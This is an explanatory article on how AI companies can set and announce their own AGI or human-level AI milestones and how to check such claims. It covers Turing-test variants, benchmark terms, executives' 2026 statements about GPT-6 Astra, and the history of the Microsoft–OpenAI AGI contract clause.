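# Self-Defined Milestones in AI: How Companies Can Declare Human-Level or General AI by Their Own Criteria, and How to Judge the Claim

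## What it means for a company to set its own AI milestone

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. "Human-level AI" is a looser term for much the same idea. AI companies and their suppliers have said that AGI is months away or already here, but there is no agreed definition or test for checking such claims. A company that makes the claim can often choose what the words mean, which test counts, which people to compare the machine with and when to announce the result. A milestone is self-defined when the party claiming it also supplies the definition, test or verdict.

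Companies word their AGI milestones differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares several. Google describes AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", Microsoft the point at which AI matches people at all tasks, and OpenAI's Charter systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Matching people at all tasks is a much stricter test than matching them at most, and OpenAI's focus on economic value leaves out the many cognitive tasks that have no labour market. None of the three definitions specifies which humans to compare AI with. Fletcher and Khan point out that a reader could take this to mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or even humanity as a whole. The definitions also leave open how many tasks AI must do better than people. One is clearly too few, since search engines have long beaten any individual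 at recalling facts and no one calls them AGI.

The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers forecast two versions of the milestone. The median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it was 2116. The dates are now old, but the 69-year gap still shows how much the definition matters. Sarma and colleagues add that a shared definition would not end the disagreement, because people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

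Verdicts on existing systems also diverge depending on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. Of the published definitions applied, one based on task performance could support the claim, but those based on a full profile of mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and presents the exercise as a demonstration, so the individual scores deserve some caution. The divergence is easier to accept because the definitions measure different things.

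### Turing's substitution

The difficulty is older than the term AGI. Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that defining "machine" and "think" by their ordinary use would turn the question into an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

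Like Turing's imitation game, later AI milestones replace an undefined question with a test that people can run. Turing conceded that "opinions will differ as to the appropriateness of the substitution", and a machine's success at the game settles the original question only for people who accept the substitution.

Even a test that people can run leaves many decisions to whoever runs it. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of Turing's game, points out that this was a forecast, not a pass mark. Experimenters have to choose the pass mark, the time limit and the instructions to the machine.

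In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave interrogators five minutes to chat with a person and a machine side by side. Their preregistered condition for passing was that interrogators do no better than chance at telling the two apart. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed when instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of games, compared with 36% when it had only minimal instructions. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona after trying five sets of instructions and seven models in an exploratory study.

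*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit and, as in Turing's original game, had men imitate women as a comparison. Only one participant mistook the language model for a person, and the paper called claims of a pass premature. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, which may explain some of the earlier passes. The model, GPT-4, was also different, so the time limit is unlikely to explain the whole difference in results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish-language version from the University of Helsinki in which every participant was both judge and respondent and had to complete at least three rounds of questioning before giving a verdict. A language model passed that version. All of these tests are called "the Turing test", so a company could choose the version that suited the headline it wanted.

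### The five parts of a milestone

Any milestone has five parts. The definition gives the meaning of the milestone's terms. The threshold is the score or condition at which the definition counts as met. The test is the set of tasks and the conditions under which the system attempts them. The measuring party runs the test and reports the result. The certifier is the person or body that decides whether the milestone counts as reached.

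Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI and proposes an unusually concrete definition, test and threshold for it. In Fletcher and Khan's account, his "Economic Turing Test" has an AI agent do a job, and the agent passes if the employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. The threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by money. But someone would still have to run hiring trials across the whole economy and declare the result, and the proposal as they describe it does not specify who would do either.

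A milestone is self-defined to the degree that the claimant holds these roles. A company holds all five if it does everything, including the announcement, but only one if it writes the definition and lets an outside laboratory choose the tasks, run them and publish the score. Timing also matters. Aguilera Briones counts it as a failure if anyone can change a threshold after the results are known, and recommends asking who may revise a criterion and what they must disclose when they do.

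### A milestone fixed from outside

The Millennium Prizes in mathematics are close to the opposite case. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems and offered a million-dollar prize for each. The conditions for winning are in the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, whose current version its board adopted in September 2018. The table compares the prize for the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an AGI claim in which the company holds every role.

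| Part | Navier–Stokes prize | AGI claim on the company's own terms |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The institute's official problem description | The company's wording |
| Threshold | A complete solution to the problem as described | A level the company picks |
| Test | Refereed publication, then at least two years of scrutiny | Tasks the company picks |
| Measuring party | Referees and mathematicians at large | The company's staff |
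| Certifier | The institute, after advice from a committee of at least three | The company or one of its officers |

Under the *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, solvers cannot submit their work to the institute. They publish it and wait for general acceptance among mathematicians. Serving members of the institute's board and scientific advisory board cannot win a prize.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer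 can check every step, and said it would not claim the prize. The company chose when to announce the result, but the institute had set the criteria for a solution, so anyone could compare the theorem with the institute's problem statement.

The institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was "deliberately unhurried". A computer-checked proof of another prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. The institute then repeated in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the principles behind the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". So a proof can be correct for years before the certifier rules on it, and the lack of a certificate in the meantime is not evidence against it.

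An outside certifier is not necessarily transparent. The institute decides at its "sole discretion", may change its own rules, gives solvers no explanation and keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years unless its boards approve an earlier release. The milestone is still external because the institute is independent of the claimant, but a company that sets its own milestone and publishes all its tests and data could well be more transparent.

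### Four kinds of claim

Statements that a company has reached AGI, or soon will, differ in how much they commit the speaker.

In a formal declaration, the company states in its own name that it has reached the milestone. Readers can fairly expect the declaration to identify the system and the definition used, and they can hold the company to it.

A contractual trigger is a term in an agreement that changes someone's rights or payments when the milestone is reached. The contract's wording determines what counts as reaching it, even if that differs greatly from what the public understands by AGI. The best-known example is the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, which the companies dropped in April 2026.

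Some companies announce that they will build a certain kind of system by a certain date. This at least puts the wording of the target on record before the result is known. The weakness is that the company usually also decides whether it has met the target.

The loosest kind is an executive's remark in an interview or on a stage. Fletcher and Khan cite Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among those who have speculated that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. Amodei pointed out that the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers. That compares the model with highly skilled people, but on only one type of work, and "a kind of AGI" is vague. Journalists can easily report such a remark as a declaration.

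### Terms from AI testing

Companies that offer evidence for a claim usually cite a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. Benchmarks become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, when the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Test questions also leak into the data developers use to train their models.

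Testers usually guard against leaks with a held-out set, a group of benchmark tasks they keep secret so that no one can train or tune a system on them. The US standards agency NIST has launched a programme on this principle, using previously unseen test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The harness is the software around a model during a test, such as its memory, tools and retry rules. Jones and Bergen's software, for example, delayed the model's messages according to their length, so that instant replies would not reveal that it was a machine. The harness can matter much more for AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluators, lists the design of the harness, which it calls "scaffolding", among the extra problems of testing agents.

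A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI. Without one, a score can be hard to interpret. In earlier Turing-test games by Jones and Bergen, which *Who are you?* summarises, the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, while the real people passed in 66%. Without the human figure, 49.7% might look like a success because it is close to chance.

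In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A company that designs its own test is therefore not necessarily avoiding a standard one.

### Why a self-set criterion can still be sound

Aguilera Briones writes that a criterion from a party that profits from the verdict is "not thereby false", and compares it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, whose content may be good but whose authorship weakens its standing as a public standard. Someone has to write the first definition, and the people who build a system often know best what it can do. An outside researcher who sets a very strict test of general intelligence has also chosen a threshold, and may have a reputation invested in it.

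A company that sets its own criterion leaves others to check the claim. OpenAI had a stake in its mathematics, but the work was easy to accept because outsiders could redo the checking without trusting the company. AGI claims rarely come in a form that allows this. Outsiders have to find out whether the company's definition matches what its audience takes the term to mean, whether the company set the threshold before seeing the score, and whether the tasks were new to the system. They also need enough detail about the harness and the human baseline to repeat the measurement.

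It saves effort to take these questions in order, since there is little point in rerunning a benchmark for a claim that nobody quite made. A judge of such a claim, for instance that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is AGI, can proceed as follows:

1. Find the exact words, who spoke them and which system they concern, and decide which of the four kinds of claim it is.
2. Work out what the speaker gains or loses if people believe it.
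3. Write down the definition and the threshold, with the date on which the company fixed each.
4. Examine the benchmark result, including the harness and any held-out set.
5. Check which people supplied the human baseline and whether they worked under comparable conditions.
6. If the company is reporting on its own dated target, compare the result with the target's original wording.
7. Look for outsiders who have repeated the measurement or had enough access to dispute it, and ask who paid them and whether they could publish freely.

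## Establishing what was claimed, by whom and about which system

An AGI claim usually reaches the public as a headline, several steps removed from what the speaker said. Checking it means going back to the recording, transcript or post and copying out the whole answer, with its date and the question that prompted it. The full answer should show which system the speaker meant, how heavily they hedged, and whether they were making a formal declaration, a reference to a contract, a forecast with a date or a passing remark. It also helps to look up how the speaker defined AGI before.

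Most of the AGI claims of 2026 came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Headlines or viral posts presented each as having announced AGI, but their statements differ a good deal.

### Huang's billion-dollar company

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang discussed AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast in March. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he claimed an AI could run such a company, though not Nvidia. Creating a company and running one are different tests, so the recording is needed to establish which one Huang proposed. As evidence, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw rather than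 the performance of one named model.

According to TechSpot's paraphrase, Huang told investors on Nvidia's 26 August earnings call that AGI made little sense as a goal and had already arrived for certain tasks. Limiting the claim to certain tasks removes most of it, because artificial general intelligence is meant to work across tasks in general.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that, along with this claim, Huang said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. This time Huang named a system, but Roytburg points out that the post did not mention the billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically build one. Luria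 added that "it's a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, does so.

The dates also conflict. If AGI already existed in March, it could not have arrived in September in the same sense of the word. Huang did not explain the difference. He may have been using a stricter definition by then, or he may simply have been welcoming a customer's new product. In any case, Nvidia did not build Astra, so his post is an executive's remark about another company's system and does not commit OpenAI to anything.

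A dated copy of the wording is worth saving because people delete posts and news outlets revise articles. Huang deleted an earlier post that gave the number of chips as 300,000. Fortune corrected its article on the Astra launch the same day and added a clarification the next day.

### Brockman and the "AGI era"

Brockman spoke about AGI at a press briefing on the day of the Astra launch, and each outlet quoted different parts of what he said. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) has the firmest version, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the Washington Post, has "I think we're there", but only after he had left it "up to the reader to decide". That headline is a fair report of his opinion but omits the hedge.

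He also made a much weaker statement, telling reporters that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He was defending a feeling, which could be reasonable even if AGI had not been reached. He was also talking about an era rather than a system, and it is hard to think of a test for being in an era.

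Another quotation reads differently once its context is restored. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) gives "I think it might be about this model" as Brockman's answer when asked whether Astra could herald AGI. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, also printed the preceding sentence, in which Brockman imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created. He was guessing how those people would answer, and he said only that it "might" be Astra.

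Brockman said "I do think we're there" at the briefing. The line does not appear in the transcript of a long interview he gave the same week, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which Stratechery recorded before the launch and published the day after. In the interview he suggested that "in some ways" we are "into the AGI era now", and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Two of those three models had not yet been released when he said this, but by the briefing he believed the threshold had been crossed.

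OpenAI was already using the phrase "AGI era" before it launched Astra. On 4 August, a month before the launch, the company's chief futurist discussed why society might already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*). If it had, Astra did not begin that era. A reader who hears that the AGI era has arrived "with Astra" should therefore ask whether the speaker means that Astra is AGI, that some earlier model was, or only that Astra came out during the period.

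### Whether OpenAI has declared AGI

A reporter at the briefing asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces the exchange from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman had already called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the former AGI clause with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

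Brockman's answer was neither a yes nor a no. He had every opportunity to make a formal declaration if he meant to, and a "spiritual concept" has no threshold to check. Siegler concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become. That is a judgement about motive, but it fits how Brockman used a memorable slogan while refusing to commit the company to it.

The company's written announcement is a better guide to its official position than a briefing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens by calling Astra the world's most intelligent and best-aligned model and cites benchmark scores in support, but the opening does not present the model as AGI. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that, unlike competitors' announcements, the post was "very matter of fact" and full of practical uses.

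Several headlines still attributed the president's opinion to the company. One is Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), although the article says Brockman was stating a personal belief and leaving users to decide. This matters because a company can disown an executive's opinion much more easily than a statement in its own name.

OpenAI does not appear to have formally declared that it had achieved AGI by early December 2026. It is hard to prove that no such statement exists, but reporters were asking for one, and it would have been among the biggest technology stories of the year, so it is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

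### Altman's forecast for the end of the year

Altman's most specific claim was a forecast that, by the end of 2026, OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. Heath (2026) reported it in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, which TIME published on 26 August after extensive interviews with OpenAI's leaders.

The forecast gives a date, which makes it easier to follow up than a claim about an era. But "internal" means that outsiders may not get to use the system, and "he would call" means that Altman decides whether it qualifies. So OpenAI could meet the forecast on 31 December without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

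The wording also implies that OpenAI did not yet have such a system in late August, when Astra was about to launch. The headline of the Japanese news site Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026) mentions both a system that "can be called AGI" by the end of the year and an Astra that already has the abilities of an AI research intern. Eight days after the TIME article appeared, Brockman told reporters "we're there". The two men may have been using different definitions, or the same definition while judging Astra differently, but in either case OpenAI has no single position that an outsider could test.

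The forecast became less precise as other outlets repeated it. Ledge.ai kept Altman's name and put the words about AGI in quotation marks. The headline of the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* translates as "OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by year-end", which presents Altman's expectation as a company promise and omits the word "internal". Its summary attributes the forecast to unnamed executives, who also put OpenAI 80% of the way to AGI. The same figure appears in ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026), a Russian version of the TIME article under a more dramatic headline. The figure is hard to interpret because there is no agreed scale for progress towards AGI, and even with one, the last 20% might take longer than the first 80%.

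On 1 September, less than a week after the TIME article, Altman appeared on the Sources podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age quotes him calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also suggested that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and decide it had arrived. Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said it would have no significance. These views are compatible, but someone who holds them all is a poor choice to certify a milestone due in four months.

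### The clipped answer at Semafor

In November, a video spread online that seemed to show Altman announcing that OpenAI had achieved AGI. *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reviewed the full exchange, which took place at a conference held by the news outlet Semafor.

The interviewer had asked Altman whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop a more capable successor and keeps improving its own abilities. Altman replied that, as with AGI, it is hard to draw a clear line. He said that one cannot simply say that there was no AGI before and now suddenly there is. People then shared the remark as a declaration of AGI. The end of that sentence does sound like an announcement when the question and the "cannot" are left out.

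Altman was cautious in the rest of the answer. He said OpenAI already uses its AI to speed up work on the next model. When asked, in effect, whether its AI designs its successors and keeps improving itself without human supervision, he emphatically said no. He added that the company could have gone further but could not be sure of doing so safely, and had chosen to slow down.

So the clip is not evidence that OpenAI declared AGI. Nor can the full answer be taken as evidence that Altman thinks AGI is still some way off, because he was rejecting the idea of a sharp line rather than placing current models on one side of it.

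Sometimes people infer a claim from even less. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 some AI enthusiasts took teasers posted by OpenAI employees as a sign that the company had reached AGI, and that Altman told them to lower their expectations. There was no original statement to find because the company had not made the claim.

Altman's answer to Semafor is also the latest indication of where the year-end forecast stands. He did not confirm or change the date in the reported exchange, and no public update had turned up by 5 December 2026. The forecast remains open, with less than four weeks to run. But if there is no clear line between having AGI and not having it, it is hard to say what would count as missing the deadline.

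### Signs of a shifting definition

Speakers rarely announce that they have changed their definition of AGI. One way to notice a change is to list a speaker's statements by date, with the system and criterion named in each.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | System | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Huang | AI agents such as OpenClaw | A $1 billion company |
| 26 August | Huang | None named | Success at certain tasks |
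| 26 August | Altman | An internal system, by the end of the year | Altman's own judgement |
| 3 September | Brockman | Possibly Astra | Left to the reader |
| 6 September | Huang | Astra | None |

Only the March row contains a criterion that an outsider could check. A criterion that disappears between two claims is the clearest sign of a shift, and readers can correct for it by applying the old criterion to the new claim. Under the March criterion, Huang's September post amounts to a claim that Astra can create a $1 billion company, for which he offered no evidence.

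A change of vocabulary is the second thing to look for. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", which assumes that a traditional understanding existed. *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) reports that by August he was telling CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes the same change of tone across the industry. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, also from 2025, he listed "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" together when describing what OpenAI was trying to build.

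Altman later suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. In July 2026 he went further, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now in the singularity," as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026) reported. The singularity usually means the point when AI drives change too fast for people to predict or control, and many accounts of it depend on AI that improves itself. Four months later, at Semafor, Altman denied that OpenAI's systems were improving themselves without supervision. By the usual definition, his July remark went well beyond what he was willing to claim when asked for details.

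AGI is poorly defined, as Altman says, and a researcher might reasonably drop the term and discuss particular abilities instead. But Altman went on using it in a forecast, and "AGI by the end of the year" can't count as a prediction if the term is too vague to matter.

Saying that the milestone has already passed, or that people will recognize it later, has a similar effect. Siegler noticed that Altman and Brockman were already describing the Astra launch as a moment people would look back on. No one can test today what people will conclude in a few years, and if AGI "whooshed by" at some unspecified time, there is no specific system to examine.

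Companies sometimes keep the term "AGI" but relax one of its requirements. In August 2025, Altman acknowledged that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, could not yet learn continuously on its own. A year later, Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that continuous learning might be what distinguishes AGI. Brockman replied that what mattered was whether a system behaves like something that can learn from its user and adapt. He considered it a matter of "details" whether the memory sits in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in notes the model writes for itself.

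Brockman has a point, because written notes have improved AI agents much more than many engineers expected. But on this view a system can count as learning while its underlying model stays the same, which is a lower bar than requiring the model itself to keep learning. Altman and Brockman are different people, so this is only a hint that OpenAI's definition changed. Brockman's description, a system that "operates the way you would expect for a real AI", also makes the standard depend on what each listener expects.

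Brockman told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted, and he admitted the same to Stratechery. Because he disclosed the change, it is less troubling than quietly dropping a criterion. However, he did not replace the old expectation with a new threshold, so listeners don't know what he now requires of a system to call it AGI.

Journalists can also make it look as if a company has changed its definition. OpenAI's Charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but Forlini's article says the company's old definition required doing all such work at least as well as humans. That version covers more tasks but requires a lower level of performance. TechRepublic compared Astra with the economic definition, while The Next Web used another OpenAI formulation, systems that are "generally smarter than humans".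 Before accusing a speaker of changing definitions, it is worth checking that both were the speaker's own.

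## What the speaker gains or loses by declaring

For almost seven years, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could have lost a great deal if OpenAI had declared AGI. A clause in their agreements changed Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI, and the companies rewrote it several times between July 2019 and April 2026. OpenAI generally stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, though the amount at stake and who had the power to decide both changed over that period.

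| Version | What AGI would have ended | Who decided | Gained from an early declaration | Gained from a late one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 licence | Microsoft's rights to new technology | OpenAI | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 2023 profit test, as reported | The same rights | OpenAI, within the profit test | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | Revenue share, exclusivity, access to research methods | OpenAI, then an expert panel | OpenAI | Microsoft, but with less to lose |
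| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Nobody | Neither | Neither |

### The "pre-AGI" licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI (2019) presented the investment as support for building AGI "with widely distributed economic benefits". According to the announcement, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal excluded AGI itself, and Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and that the income would pay for its efforts to build AGI.

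OpenAI would have regained control of the technology by declaring early, while every year without a declaration extended Microsoft's licence. But OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's money and computers, so it had good reason to avoid a quarrel.

The Information reports that industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy in 2019, so Microsoft's executives had few reservations about letting OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access by deciding that OpenAI's AI could outsmart humans.

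Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI gave it no interest in any technology OpenAI developed after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026). OpenAI's board could therefore have shut Microsoft out of the newest models by declaring AGI. This mattered more as Microsoft's investment grew to $13 billion. In May 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against both companies. Nadella said Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reports.

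### The $100 billion test

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete criterion in 2023 but did not publish it. The Information reported it in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which was about $100 billion.

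The figure came from the limit OpenAI had placed on its investors' returns. It closely matched Microsoft's own expectations, according to evidence at the Musk trial. GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, about seven times the money. Under a test set near that level, Microsoft could expect to lose its rights only once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay it almost everything it was owed. The test makes sense as a commercial safeguard, but it measures what investors are due, which has no obvious connection with how intelligent a system is.

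According to a footnote in the memo, Microsoft's maximum return would rise by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling in four years. If the AGI test were tied to that maximum, the bar for AGI would also roughly double, even if nobody's view of what intelligence requires had changed.

A program could meet a profit criterion without having general abilities. For example, a program that only chooses which advertisement to show each visitor to a website might earn its owner the required $100 billion over some years, if it were good enough and enough websites used it. It would still be unable to write a letter or book a train.

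The second is a system that can do any desk job as well as a capable person, while several rivals sell equally good ones. Competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the machines, and most of the benefit would go to customers. The system would be general by almost anyone's definition but might never earn its maker $100 billion. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave them like the taxi apps Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple.

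The reported contract may have excluded the first case. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit figure as an addition to an earlier requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. An advertising program would fail that requirement. The second case remains possible, because a system could meet the requirement and still fall short on profit.

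The test was also less objective than its round number makes it seem. It concerned the *ability* to generate profit, so a system could in principle have qualified before earning anything, based on a forecast that others could have disputed. In practice, the test probably ruled out an early declaration, because OpenAI was losing money and, as The Decoder reports, did not expect an annual profit until 2029. OpenAI still had something to gain by declaring early, but it would have had trouble defending the claim.

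### The expert panel

The clause caused friction in 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* summarises a press report that OpenAI executives, including Altman, thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark. Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Each man's view of the technology matched his company's financial interest, though both may have been sincere, and Altman could well have been optimistic about AGI without the contract.

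OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval that autumn to restructure as a for-profit company, and the two companies settled the matter in the same negotiation. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, OpenAI would still be the party to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end three things:

- the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft, although the new terms spread the payments over a longer period;
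- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to offering it through its Azure cloud service;
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

Microsoft was much better protected than before. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and the restructuring removed the cap on its returns. It also held about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth about $135 billion.

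The revenue share was the largest regular payment at stake. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts it at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI would have kept an extra $20 of every $100 in sales after verification. But as a 27% shareholder, Microsoft would have had a claim on roughly $5 of that, so its net loss would have been about $15. This crude calculation ignores tax and the value of exclusivity, but it shows that the companies' interests were less opposed than they had been in 2019.

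Microsoft even had a small reason to welcome a declaration. The new terms allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but any models it built for this purpose using OpenAI's technology had to stay below certain limits on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI. Those limits were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably did not constrain Microsoft much.

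The companies published very little about the panel, although it looked like an outside certifier. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that they had not named its members, stated its criteria or even defined AGI. They had not explained how they would choose the members either, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*. The published terms refer to AGI repeatedly without defining it, so they do not support the suggestion in TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* that the deal made AGI a formal, technical milestone.

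There is no sign that the companies ever appointed the panel or published its criteria. They could have appointed it or agreed on criteria privately, but six months later the terms that gave the panel its role were gone.

Even with good members, the panel would have had limited power. The published terms gave it a role only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it could have rejected a premature claim but could not have forced OpenAI to declare sooner.

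Other industries have found better triggers for large payments. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers take on the risk of a disaster in exchange for regular payments. A vaguely worded bond led to a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008, and issuers have since moved towards conditions such as the wind speed at a named place. Companies that buy experimental drugs often tie part of the price to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration before a set date. In both cases the parties can observe the event without first agreeing on how to define a difficult term. Having an independent panel decide whether a system is AGI is better than leaving the decision to OpenAI, but the panel would still have to agree on what AGI means.

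### From "unchanged" to gone

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft both posted a joint statement to reassure people that the new deal did not alter their partnership. It included the line "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders could learn from this that a contractual definition existed and that the October arrangement still applied, but not what the definition was. It may have been the profit test or something newer, though a test based on investors' maximum returns would have been hard to apply once Microsoft's returns had no maximum.

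The incentives were the same as in October. OpenAI would have gained financially from an early declaration if the panel accepted it, and the money would have been especially welcome because, as Reuters pointed out, the company was preparing to go public.

Two months later the clause was gone. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI must pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but other companies can now license them too.

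The announcement does not mention AGI, so it is an inference, although a safe one, that the clause has ended. Willison made the same inference but qualified it with "as far as I can tell". Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, states it outright and adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI may never have to announce AGI. Brockman confirmed the end of the clause in September when he told reporters that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

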